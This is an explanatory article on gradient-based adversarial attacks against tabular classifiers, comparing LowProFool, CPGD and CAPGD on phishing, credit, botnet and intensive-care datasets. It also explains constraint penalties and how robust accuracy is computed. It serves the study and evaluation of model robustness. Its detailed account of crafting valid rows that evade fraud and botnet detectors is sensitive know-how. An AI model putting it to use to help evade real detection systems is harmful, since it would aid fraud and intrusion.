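# Comparing gradient attacks on tabular classifiers: robust accuracy, random seeds and overlap of successes

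## Tabular classifiers, adversarial examples and feature constraints

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each row of a table to a class. A row may describe a loan application, a web address or a patient in intensive care. Each column holds one feature, such as an amount, a count, a yes-or-no value or a choice from a fixed list. Banks use these models to predict which borrowers will repay, and network operators use them to detect traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker.

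An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers first studied the effect on images, where pixel changes too small for a viewer to notice can make a model mislabel an image it had classified correctly. Tabular classifiers can be attacked in the same way. The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) gives the example of a fraud detector that accepts a fraudulent payment once the amount changes from 100 to 101 euros.

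A gradient attack uses the derivative of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, to look for such an alteration. The derivative shows whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the loss, and the attack takes a series of small steps in the direction that increases it. A search attack instead tries many candidate rows, for example with a genetic algorithm, and needs no derivative. Gradient attacks require a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, which is true of neural networks but not of ensembles of decision trees, long the standard tool for tables.

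A paper that introduces a new attack usually reports that it beats the older ones. For example, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares three gradient attacks, LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD, and concludes that CAPGD is the strongest. Judging that conclusion takes care because whether an attack on tabular data counts as successful depends on rules that don't apply to images.

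### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a list of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and powers. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the one relevant here. The attacker knows the model and all its parameters, the features it uses, and the constraints that genuine rows satisfy. The attacker can directly edit only some of the features, and can submit the edited row only if it satisfies the constraints. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same assumptions and describes them as the worst case.

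Attacks that use such full access are usually called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 attacks in the literature, of which 23 are white-box, 32 are black-box and 6 fall in between. All 19 that they class as gradient-based are white-box, because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters.

Few real attackers have white-box access. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) points out that in credit scoring, the applicant can alter some features, but the bank derives others internally by a procedure outsiders cannot see. White-box results are therefore a poor guide to how many fraudsters would succeed. They are still a sensible starting point for comparing attacks, because both attacks use the same information, so unequal access cannot explain a difference between them.

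### The allowed set

Let x be the original row, written as a list of numbers, and δ the change that an attack adds to it. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues allow exactly the changes in the set

Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω },

where Ω stands for the feature constraints. The attack succeeds on x if it finds a δ in this set for which the model assigns x + δ to a wrong class.

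The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. Epsilon (ε) is the largest distance allowed between the original and the attacked row, and the 2024 comparison sets it to 0.5 on every dataset. This limit is meaningful only if the features share a scale, and the 2021 framework assumes that each runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, an epsilon of 0.5 lets an attack move one feature by half its range, or 25 features by a tenth of their range each. If the term of a loan can only be 36 or 60 months, switching from one to the other is a distance of 1, which exceeds the limit.

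The same epsilon is also tighter on some datasets than on others. The greatest possible distance between two rows is the square root of the number of features, or about 6.9 for a loan dataset with 47 features and 27.5 for a botnet dataset with 756. In their 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.2 for the loans and 4 for the botnet traffic, a twentyfold difference.

The distance limit comes from image research, where a small distance is a reasonable proxy for a change that nobody notices. The link is weak for tables. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single feature but makes the applicant a different case, one that a lender might rightly refuse. They also report a more radical objection from Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, that an attacker who gets what they want with a feasible row is a threat whether or not the change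 is small. *TabularBench* keeps the L2 norm because it is well established, but acknowledges that researchers have not tested the rival measures of imperceptibility against human judgement. Epsilon is best read as a convention that holds two attacks to the same limit, not as an estimate of the risk of getting caught.

### Four types of constraint

Ω contains four kinds of constraint. Immutability fixes the features that an attacker cannot change, such as the 19 features of the loan dataset that the lender controls. Boundaries set a minimum and a maximum for each feature. Types determine whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category. Relations, which cause most of the difficulty, tie features to one another.

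Simonetto and colleagues give an example from credit scoring that combines two rules. The term of a loan must be 36 or 60 months, and the applicant's open accounts must not exceed the total number of accounts:

((term = 36) or (term = 60)) and (open accounts ≤ total accounts)

This formula is written in a small language from the 2021 framework. The language can add, subtract, multiply and divide constants and feature values, compare the results, and join the comparisons with "and" or "or". It can also express conditional rules. In a dataset of web addresses, for example, "if the address contains http, it contains a slash" becomes "the count of http is zero, or the count of slashes is above zero". A formula may also refer to a feature's value before the attack. Botnet data need this because one of their rules forbids the attacker to reduce the number of connections below its original value.

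An attacked row is valid if it satisfies all the constraints. This requirement reflects how such systems work in practice. *TabularBench* describes a monitoring step that checks the relations between features and quarantines any row that breaks them, so the attack fails even if the classifier would have misclassified the row. Nishad and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in industrial plants, where a separate layer of anomaly detection checks sensor and actuator readings against the physical laws that link them.

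The rules that define a valid row can be incomplete or too strict. Most researchers who explicitly enforce relations between features write them by hand from domain knowledge, and a missing rule lets an impossible row count as valid. Rules that are too strict reject realistic rows. In the loan dataset, the boundaries are the extreme values in the training data, so a genuine applicant with a slightly higher income than anyone in that data would break them.

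### Why image attacks fail on tables

The standard gradient attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it uses the sign of the gradient to move every feature slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then brings the result back within epsilon of the original input if it has moved further than that. The result is still a valid image, because the attack only makes pixels slightly brighter or darker.

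A loan application is less forgiving. One relation in the loan dataset is the ordinary formula for the monthly instalment I on a loan of amount L at interest rate R over T months:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months, the instalment is 332.14. If one small step raises the amount to 10,050 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the row describes a loan that no bank could have issued, because the formula now gives an instalment of 333.80. The same step might also move the term by a hundredth of its range, to 36.24 months, which breaks another rule.

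Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD against two neural networks, one trained on loan data and one on botnet traffic, and recorded separately whether each attacked row fooled the model and whether it satisfied the constraints. PGD fooled the model for 22.2% of the original rows in the loan data and 100% in the botnet traffic, but none of the rows it produced were valid. They then passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver, which looked for a nearby row that satisfied the constraints. For the botnet traffic, the solver always found one, but the model classified all of them correctly. For the loan data, it found a valid row in only 2.43% of cases, and none of those fooled the model either.

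A search attack in the same experiment found valid adversarial rows for 97.48% of the loans and for all of the botnet traffic. PGD therefore scored those zeros because it missed such rows, not because the two models were robust.

Image attacks can disturb the distribution of tabular data as well as break explicit rules. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows this on Adult, a dataset of census records, using the fast gradient sign method, a one-step relative of PGD. The attacked rows move visibly away from the original distribution, because a limit on distance does not preserve correlations between features or the boundaries of categories. An analyst could spot such rows as outliers even without a written rule.

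In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues tested a large collection of models. Among those with standard training, they found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness once the constraints apply. Attacks that ignore constraints therefore don't reliably rank these models by constrained robustness, and their results can't be scaled to estimate it.

### The datasets and models

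The comparison of LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD uses four datasets. Each dataset has one critical class, the class that an attacker wants to escape, and the attacks target only rows from that class.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Relations | Critical class (share of rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | phishing detection | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | phishing addresses (50%) |
| LCLD | credit scoring | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 | loans not repaid (20%) |
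| CTU | botnet detection | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | botnet traffic (0.7%) |
| WIDS | survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 | patients who died (8.6%) |

URL is the simplest of the four datasets. One of its relations is that a host name cannot be longer than the address containing it. LCLD comes from the public records of Lending Club, an American lender, and has 28 features, or 47 once each category has its own column. Seven of its ten relations are non-linear, including the instalment formula. Every loan in the data was granted, and the model predicts which ones the borrower will fail to repay, although the study calls this critical class "rejected loans". CTU contains network traffic from a Czech university, with 324 features that an attacker cannot change and by far the longest list of rules. It has few botnet rows. The 2021 experiments had 389 to attack, so one percentage point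 on CTU is about four rows.

Unlike the other datasets, WIDS has no obvious attacker. A phisher, a borrower and a botnet operator all have a clear reason to deceive a classifier, but it is hard to say who would falsify a dying patient's readings so that a model predicts survival. WIDS is still useful for testing attacks on medical data with many features, though the results are less informative about real threats.

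Published descriptions of the constraints differ slightly. The main text of *Constrained Adaptive Attack* calls all 14 URL relations linear, while its appendix lists 7 as linear and 7 as conditional. The paper also describes all 360 CTU constraints as linear, whereas the 2021 framework lists 326 as linear and 34 as non-linear. The summary table in *TabularBench* gives 9 relations for LCLD and 31 for WIDS, while the appendix gives 10 and 30. The disagreements over which constraints are linear matter more than these differences of one, because a gradient attack may handle one kind of constraint and not the other. Anyone explaining a result by constraint type should check the code first.

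On each dataset the researchers trained five neural architectures:

- TabTransformer uses self-attention, the mechanism at the heart of large language models, to represent each categorical feature in the context of the others.
- TabNet runs a row through a sequence of sub-networks and uses attention to choose which features each one works on.
- RLN (regularization learning networks) learns how strongly to penalise the weights of the network, which leaves very few of them active.
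- STG (stochastic gates) learns random gates that switch features on or off, and in this way selects a subset.
- VIME trains an encoder on corrupted rows, without labels, before a second stage of training brings the labels in.

A setting is one dataset paired with one trained architecture, so four datasets and five architectures give 20 settings. *TabularBench* compares the models with XGBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random row of the critical class above a random row of the other class. The best network scores 0.996 on CTU, against 0.994 for XGBoost, and 0.722 on LCLD, against 0.723. XGBoost leads slightly on URL (0.993 to 0.986) and on WIDS (0.887 to 0.874). Someone might plausibly deploy any of these networks, so their weaknesses matter.

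### How researchers have compared attacks so far

A shared test bed of this kind is unusual. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in early 2025, followed up citations, and found 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on tabular models. The studies use 61 datasets, more than half of which appear in only one study. Twelve studies use a single dataset and another 22 use two. Some datasets have no conceivable attacker, such as Fisher's 1936 measurements of iris flowers, which the review mentions.

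Forty-four studies take some account of feasibility, but they enforce different constraints. Feature types and boundaries are enforced in 38 studies, immutable features in 33 and relations between features in 28. Only 13 studies enforce all of these. The choice of rule can greatly change the published numbers. Against the 2021 botnet model, the same PGD attack on the same rows has a success rate of 100% under a rule that ignores constraints and 0% under one that enforces them.

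Then there is the choice of measure. Most studies report either the attack success rate, the share of attacked rows that the attack breaks, or robust accuracy, the share of rows that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. Six use an "evasion increase rate" instead, three an average probability of success, and one credit-scoring study counts the money that the bank would lose. Only 18 studies address the cost of an attack. Some of them give running time, others the number of queries to the model, and one divides success by time. Rerunning the older attacks under common conditions would settle many of these differences, but public code exists for only 21 of the 61 attacks, by the count in the review's tables. (Its discussion section turns the figure round and has 21 attacks without code.)

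So a higher success rate in a newer paper may come from a better attack, or from easier data, looser rules, a larger epsilon or more computing time. Even when the data, rules, epsilon and computing time are the same, an average doesn't show whether two attacks succeed on different rows, and an attack that makes random choices may have had a lucky run. What must researchers measure before they can call one attack stronger than another?

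## How LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD search for an adversarial row

LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD all follow the gradient of a model's loss, but they optimise different quantities and use different rules to choose which row to return. Some of the gap between their results comes from these differences rather than from data or computing time. CPGD and CAPGD extend projected gradient descent, and LowProFool is closely related to it, so it helps to understand that method first.

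### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts from the original row, or from a random point near it, and repeats a single update:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · ∇L(xₖ))

Here xₖ is the row after k steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. P is the projection back into the epsilon ball, the set of all points within epsilon of the original row. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack tries to increase the loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, the model's prediction changes once p drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a loss above about 0.69.

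Under the L2 norm, if a step ends outside the ball, P shrinks the whole change until its length equals epsilon. For example, a change of 0.6 in one feature and 0.8 in another has length 1, so at an epsilon of 0.5 the projection halves it to 0.3 and 0.4. The norm also affects the step. Using only the sign of the gradient suits a limit on the largest change to any one pixel, but under an L2 limit the attack normally follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length 1, so that η is the distance the row moves before projection.

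PGD has known weaknesses even on images. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that its result depends heavily on a step size the user has to choose. The loss also tends to level off after a few iterations, so running PGD longer helps little, and the method does not adjust when progress stops.

Croce and Hein also identify a problem with the cross-entropy loss. Its slope is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class, so it almost disappears when the model is very confident in that class. For one image model, the computed gradient was exactly zero in nearly every coordinate, and PGD made the model look far more robust than it was. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, gave a much more accurate assessment.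 Croce and Hein proposed a replacement loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it requires a third-highest class score, so it can't be used on models with only two classes, like all those in the tabular comparison.

### LowProFool

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, designed LowProFool with a human reviewer in mind. An expert who reads a loan application will look hard at the applicant's income and hardly at all at the number of pets. An attacker should therefore leave income alone and work through features like the pets. To express this, they replace the ordinary distance with a weighted one:

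d(r) = ‖v ⊙ r‖₂

The list r holds the change to each feature, v holds the importance of each feature, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In place of an expert's judgement, LowProFool sets v to the absolute correlation between each feature and the label, scaled to length 1. The LowProFool paper uses correlation for its simplicity and acknowledges that other definitions would also work.

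Suppose income has a weight of 0.6 and a minor feature has a weight of 0.1. Changing income by a tenth of its range gives a weighted length of 0.06, while changing the minor feature by half its range gives 0.05. LowProFool therefore penalizes the second change less, although its unweighted length is five times as great and would reach an epsilon limit of 0.5.

The attack looks for a change that makes the following sum as small as possible:

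g(r) = loss(x + r, target class) + λ · ‖v ⊙ r‖₂

The first term falls as the model's prediction moves towards the attacker's target class. The second grows as the change becomes more noticeable, and the trade-off factor λ sets how heavily it counts against the first. When only one feature has moved, this penalty grows by λ times that feature's weight per unit of change. In the 2024 comparison, Simonetto and colleagues set λ to 8.5. Income in the example would then move only if the first term fell by more than 5.1 per unit of change, compared with 0.85 for the minor feature. If λ is too high, the attack may fail on a row that can reach the other class with a small change only by altering important features.

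LowProFool starts from the unchanged row and takes small steps down the gradient of g, clipping every feature to the range seen in the data after each step. After the last iteration, it returns the visited point with the smallest weighted distance among those the model put in the other class. LowProFool lowers the loss of the wrong class, whereas PGD raises the loss of the right one, so the slope of its first term is proportional to p instead of 1 − p. Its gradient therefore stays strong on confident models, where PGD's fades.

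LowProFool has no epsilon, so *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) classes it as an unbounded attack and PGD as a bounded one. LowProFool keeps the weighted distance small, but a row can still end up further from the original than an epsilon of 0.5 allows, and a test that enforces epsilon will then reject it.

The original experiments used four credit datasets. On the one built from Lending Club loans, LowProFool changed the model's prediction for 94.4% of the test rows. DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest change across the model's decision boundary, did so for 99.6%. LowProFool's changes were longer on average than DeepFool's by the ordinary distance (0.124 against 0.107) but shorter by the weighted one (0.014 against 0.024), as intended. These results fit *TabAttackBench*'s (2025) description of LowProFool as a version of DeepFool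 updated for tables.

It is less clear how well the design achieves imperceptibility, because Ballet and colleagues measured it with the same feature weights that the attack uses. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* used other measures and found LowProFool the most perceptible of the three unbounded attacks tested. Like PGD, LowProFool made relatively large changes to features whose values normally vary little.

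LowProFool's objective and clipping both treat each feature separately, which is the larger problem for this comparison. If the attack raises the loan amount without changing the monthly instalment, g does not penalise the mismatch. The method also assumes continuous features. Ballet and colleagues treated whole numbers as continuous, dropped unordered categories from their data, and counted any change of class as a success. Their 94.4% on the Lending Club loans therefore does not show how many valid adversarial rows the attack can find. Simonetto and colleagues included LowProFool because it was, as far as they knew, the only other public gradient attack on tables that could be extended to every type of feature. Even with that extension, it can produce a valid row only if its changes happen to preserve all the relations between features.

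### CPGD and its penalties

CPGD, short for constrained projected gradient descent, brings the relations into the loss. When Simonetto and colleagues introduced it in 2021, they concluded from the failure of plain PGD that the attack has to take account of the constraints while it computes the change. CPGD therefore climbs a penalised loss:

L′(x) = loss(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

The sum runs over every constraint ω in Ω. Each penalty is zero when the row satisfies the constraint and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The translation from rule to penalty is mechanical:

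| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | abs(a − b) |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ) |
| a is one of b₁, …, bₙ | the smallest abs(a − bᵢ) |
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

The symbol τ stands for a tiny positive number, 0.00001 in the 2024 paper's example, which makes an exact tie count as a violation.

The loan rule from the previous section requires a term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than total accounts. Its penalty is

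min(abs(term − 36), abs(term − 60)) + max(0, open − total)

An applicant with a 36-month term, 10 open accounts and 11 in total has a penalty of zero. Suppose a gradient step changes the row to 40 months, 12 open accounts and 11 in total. The penalty becomes min(4, 20) + max(0, 1) = 5. The slopes of this expression then push CPGD toward a shorter term, fewer open accounts and a higher total.

The penalty pulls the term only towards the nearer permitted value, which is 36 months for terms between 36 and 48 and 60 months for terms between 48 and 60. It peaks at 12 at the 48-month midpoint, so it resists any gradual move from one permitted term to the other. This matters little for this feature, because switching between the two terms exceeds an epsilon of 0.5 anyway. But the same shape appears wherever a rule contains an "or", and some of those switches are within epsilon.

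A small penalty doesn't always mean that a row is nearly valid, either. For example, one rule for web addresses requires "no http, or more than zero slashes". An address with one "http" and no slash has a penalty of min(1, 0.00001), which adding a hundred-thousandth of a slash would remove. But slashes come in whole numbers, so the row is a full unit away from being valid.

The penalised loss also has no weights, so the balance between its parts depends on the units. If CPGD measures the term in months, as the printed formula implies, a term of 40 months adds a penalty of 4. To offset that, the attack would have to lower the model's probability for the correct class from near 1 to about 0.02. If CPGD scales the term so that 36 months is 0 and 60 months is 1, the same violation adds only 0.17, which hardly matters. The model's confidence also affects the balance. When its probability for the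 correct class is 0.99, the slope of the cross-entropy is a hundredth of its maximum, while the penalties keep their full slope, so the constraints largely determine where the next step goes.

In the 2021 version of CPGD, the gradient includes only the convex penalties, meaning those without separate local minima. A repair function handles the rest by directly resetting the features involved. This version repairs the row and then projects it. As described in the 2024 paper, CPGD and CAPGD both project the row before repairing it.

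The order of projection and repair determines which requirement can fail at the end of a step. Projection moves a row along the straight line back to the original. If both ends of that line satisfy a linear relation, every point between them does too, so projection preserves linear relations. The instalment formula isn't linear, so projecting last can break it again. Repairing last keeps the formula exact but can push the row out of the epsilon ball. For example, if a row is already at distance 0.5 with its instalment unchanged, and the repair moves the instalment by a tenth of its range, the new distance is 0.51.

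The 2021 experiments show that CPGD's two goals, validity and misclassification, can conflict badly. Against the loan network, the attack found valid rows for 61.68% of the originals and misclassified rows for 22.03%, but rows that were both for only 9.85%. If validity and misclassification had been unrelated, about 13.6% would have been both. The conflict was worse against the botnet network, where adding the constraint penalties reduced the share of rows that fooled the model from 100% with plain PGD to 17.57% with CPGD, yet produced no valid rows. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the number of constraints, because each of the 360 adds its own term to the loss and the gradients of these terms point in different and sometimes opposite directions.

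They also used this weakness as a defence. They added yes-or-no features to the loan data, each showing whether exactly one of two chosen features is at or above its average, and required every row to keep these new features correct. Their values jump between 0 and 1, so a gradient attack has no useful slope to follow. CPGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero. Valid adversarial rows were still plentiful, but CPGD could no longer find them. The search attack, which needs no slopes, still had a success rate of 80.43%, down from 97.48%.

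### CAPGD line by line

CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) uses the same penalised loss as CPGD but maximises it differently. Simonetto and colleagues suspected four causes of CPGD's low success rate: it shrinks its step size on a fixed schedule, doesn't react to progress, doesn't check the constraints between iterations, and always starts from the original row. CAPGD runs as follows, where N is the number of iterations.

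1. Set the step size η to twice epsilon and move once from the starting row: x₁ = P(x₀ + η · ∇L′(x₀)).
2. Store either x₀ or x₁ as the best row so far, whichever has the higher penalised loss.
3. Compute a trial point: zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · ∇L′(xₖ)).
4. Combine the trial step with the previous move: xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).
5. Repair the equality constraints in xₖ₊₁.
6. If xₖ₊₁ has a higher penalised loss than the stored row, store it instead.
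7. If k is a checkpoint and a halving condition holds, halve η.
8. Repeat from the trial point for k = 1 up to N − 1, then return the stored row.

With epsilon at 0.5, CAPGD's first step has length 1, the full width of the ball. This assumes the gradient is rescaled to length 1. The printed update omits the rescaling, but a step size of twice epsilon makes sense as a distance only with it. From the original row, such a step overshoots the ball, and the projection returns the row to the surface. The first step is in effect a plain PGD step, because the relations have almost no influence on the direction until the second step. The original row satisfies all the relations, so every penalty is zero. The slope of each penalty is generally zero too, because software normally assigns a slope of zero to the sharp point of an absolute value.

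Combining the previous move with the new one is called momentum. Suppose a feature has just risen from 0.40 to 0.50, and the next gradient step alone would take it to 0.54. CAPGD moves it to 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.555, slightly past 0.54. If the gradient had reversed and the step alone would have taken the feature to 0.46, CAPGD would have moved it only to 0.495. Momentum therefore damps the back-and-forth that CAPGD's large initial steps cause.

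The repair operator handles rules of the form "this feature equals that expression". When such a rule fails, the operator sets the feature to the value of the expression. In the earlier example of a loan raised to 10,050, it replaces the instalment with the correct 333.80. Gradient steps alone would move towards that figure but almost never reach it exactly. The operator also preserves bounds, feature types and features that the attacker cannot change. It leaves all other relations to the penalties, including "at most" rules and rules with an "or". Its usefulness therefore depends on the dataset. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair step from each iteration, the attack got weaker only on the loan data.

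Even equalities can be violated after repair, because the operator goes through the rules only once, in order. If one rule sets an instalment from the loan amount and a later rule resets the amount, the instalment is wrong again until the next iteration. Repair can also move a row beyond epsilon, as described above. During the run, the projection at the start of the next update corrects this, but no projection follows the last repair. The CAPGD code in TabularBench has a setting for a margin on epsilon, 0.05 by default, which presumably leaves room for such overshoots.

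Finally, CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point in the epsilon ball. A search from the original row alone can get stuck at a local maximum surrounded by invalid rows. The random start gives the attack a second chance, but it will usually break several relations, and the penalties then have to undo the damage. The random starting point is the only random part of the algorithm, so it is the only thing that changes with the attack seed.

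### The step-size rule from Auto-PGD

The adaptive part of CAPGD comes from Auto-PGD, an image attack that Croce and Hein proposed to remedy PGD's weaknesses. The first step of twice epsilon, the momentum of 0.75, the checkpoints, the two conditions for halving the step size and the stored best row all come from Auto-PGD, with the same constants. Simonetto and colleagues added the penalised loss, the repair and the use of both starting points. CAPGD's released code also keeps defaults from image attacks. It limits the largest single change to an epsilon of 8/255, a fraction based on the 255 steps of pixel brightness. Rerunning the tabular comparison requires changing the norm to L2 and epsilon to 0.5.

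The idea behind the rule is to explore with long steps and then refine with short ones, switching when progress stalls. Checkpoints come at fixed fractions of the run. The first two fractions are p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

This gives 0.22, 0.41, 0.57, 0.70, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99. CAPGD runs for 10 iterations, so multiplying by 10 and rounding up puts the checkpoints at 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. As printed, the loop ends at k = 9, so the checkpoint at 10 is never reached, and the one at 9 has no effect because it comes after the final update. The other five can affect the search. If the step halves at each of them, it shrinks from 1 to about 0.03 by the last update.

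At a checkpoint, either of two conditions halves the step. The first compares the number of recent updates that raised the penalised loss with a threshold:

number of increases since the last checkpoint < 0.75 × number of updates since the last checkpoint

The text of the CAPGD paper contradicts this formula by stating that the condition holds if the loss has risen in at least 75% of the steps, which would halve the step size when the attack is doing well. The inequality in the formula is correct and agrees with Croce and Hein, who keep the step size when at least 75% of the updates succeed.

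The second condition holds if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then. It detects when the loss repeatedly rises but never exceeds its earlier maximum.

With so few iterations, the first condition requires every update between checkpoints to raise the loss if the step size is to stay the same. Three updates precede the first checkpoint, and 75% of three is 2.25, so all three must succeed. Two updates precede the second checkpoint and one precedes each later checkpoint, so these must all succeed too. In a run of 100 iterations, the first checkpoint comes after 22 updates, and 17 successes are enough. Croce and Hein plotted Auto-PGD's performance for budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations, so CAPGD uses their schedule for a shorter run than any they plotted.

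In their tests on 43 image models trained to resist attack, all using the cross-entropy loss for the attack, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 models. But average robust accuracy was only 0.84 points lower under Auto-PGD (54.00%) than under the best single variant (54.84%). On images, then, the rule's main benefit was removing the need to tune a step size. A large advantage for CAPGD over CPGD on tables would need a further explanation, such as a poor step schedule in CPGD or the other changes that CAPGD makes.

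When Auto-PGD halves its step, it also returns to the best point found so far, so that the finer search happens near it. CAPGD's published pseudo-code halves the step but continues from the current point. The TabularBench code has an option called "best_restart", on by default, whose name could refer either to this return or to choosing the best of several runs. Someone who reimplements CAPGD from the paper alone may therefore build a slightly different attack from the one in the library.

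### The row that CAPGD returns

CAPGD returns the point with the highest penalised loss. That point need not be a valid adversarial row, even if the attack has passed through one. Suppose a run visits these three rows:

| Row | Probability of correct class | Loss | Penalties | Penalised loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | valid, classified correctly |
| A | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | valid, misclassified |
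| B | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.80 | invalid, misclassified |

Row A is a success if it lies within epsilon. CAPGD discards it in favour of B because B's greater effect on the model outweighs the penalty for the rule it breaks. The evaluation then records a failure because B is invalid. The printed loop never tests whether a row is both valid and misclassified, although Simonetto and colleagues suspected that the lack of a check between iterations was one of CPGD's faults. The penalties and the repair only make valid rows more likely.

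CAPGD can also fail in the opposite way, by returning the original row unchanged. When a run starts from the original row, that row is itself a candidate, with no penalties and a small positive loss. If every step breaks so many relations that the penalties exceed the gain in loss, no later point can score higher than the original. This is more likely on a dataset with hundreds of relations. In the results, the failure would look the same as a robust model, because in both cases the output is a valid row that the classifier gets right.

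CAPGD's recorded successes are therefore a lower bound on the number of valid adversarial rows it visits. Testing every candidate during the run and keeping any that passes could only increase the number of successes. LowProFool would also benefit from this change. It chooses its final row only from those the model misclassifies, which avoids one of CAPGD's errors, but it picks the one with the smallest weighted distance even if that row violates the relations or lies outside epsilon.

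## How robust accuracy is computed

An attack returns an altered version of each original row. For every attack, Simonetto and colleagues count an altered row as a success only if it satisfies all the feature constraints, the model assigns it to the wrong class, and its distance from the original does not exceed epsilon. This test runs outside the attack, so it applies equally to CAPGD and to LowProFool, whose search ignores both epsilon and relations.

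### From rows to percentages

Suppose the test data contain n rows of the critical class, and the model classifies c of them correctly. The attack runs only on those c rows. If s of its outputs pass the test, then

clean accuracy = c / n

robust accuracy = (c − s) / n

attack success rate = s / c

It follows that robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

In this formula, rows that the model misclassifies before any attack stay in the total and count as wrong, because an attacker who may change a row by up to epsilon may also leave it unchanged. For example, a botnet row that the model already classifies as ordinary traffic needs no change. Invalid outputs count as correctly classified, whatever class the model gives them, because a deployed system would quarantine them.

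Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid example as correctly classified when they compute robust accuracy. They state this two sentences after defining robust accuracy as "the accuracy of valid examples generated by a given attack", which on its own suggests that invalid rows are left out of the calculation. Their pseudo-code for CAA, a combined attack that runs CAPGD and then the search attack MOEVA on the remaining rows, confirms the rule. It puts rows that the model already misclassifies straight into the output, and wherever the attack fails, it puts back the original row, which the model classifies correctly.

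An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. It reproduces the published figures for TabTransformer on URL, 93.6% before the attack and 10.9% under CAPGD. Of 1,000 phishing addresses, the model classifies 936 correctly. For 827 of these, CAPGD returns a row that passes the whole test. For another 73, its output fools the model but breaks a constraint. For the last 36, it returns a valid row that the model still classifies as phishing. The split between 73 and 36 is arbitrary, because the paper gives no such breakdown.

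| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, invalid rows count as correct | (936 − 827) / 1,000 | 10.9% |
| Robust accuracy, validity ignored | 36 / 1,000 | 3.6% |
| Robust accuracy, invalid rows dropped | 36 / 927 | 3.9% |
| Attack success rate | 827 / 936 | 88.4% |

Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% does not give the attack success rate. Here it gives 89.1%, which wrongly counts 64 errors the model made without CAPGD as attack successes.

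Within one setting, robust accuracy and attack success rate always rank attacks in the same order, because clean accuracy is the same for all of them. Across settings, the orders can differ. CAPGD lowers TabNet's accuracy on LCLD from 67.4% to 6.3%, a drop of 61.1 points, compared with 82.7 points in the URL example, but its success rate is higher on LCLD, at 90.7%. The drop is smaller only because TabNet classified fewer of the bad loans correctly before the attack.

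Neither measure shows why an attack failed. LowProFool leaves TabTransformer's accuracy on URL at 93.6%, the same as before the attack. The attack may never have changed the model's decision, or it may have changed the decision hundreds of times but broken a rule or the distance limit each time. These failures need different fixes, so it is useful to publish the separate counts, as Simonetto and colleagues did when they introduced CPGD.

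### Why the result is only an upper bound

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. They define the quantity that an attack is supposed to estimate:

true robust accuracy = 1 − P(some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes the model misclassify x + δ)

P is the probability over rows drawn from the data. For constrained tables, x + δ must also satisfy Ω.

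The definition covers every allowed change, but an attack tries only a few. If the attack finds a valid adversarial row, the original is not robust. If it finds none, either none exists or the attack missed one. Robust accuracy counts the row as safe in both cases, so the measured figure can be higher than the true one for the tested rows, but never lower.

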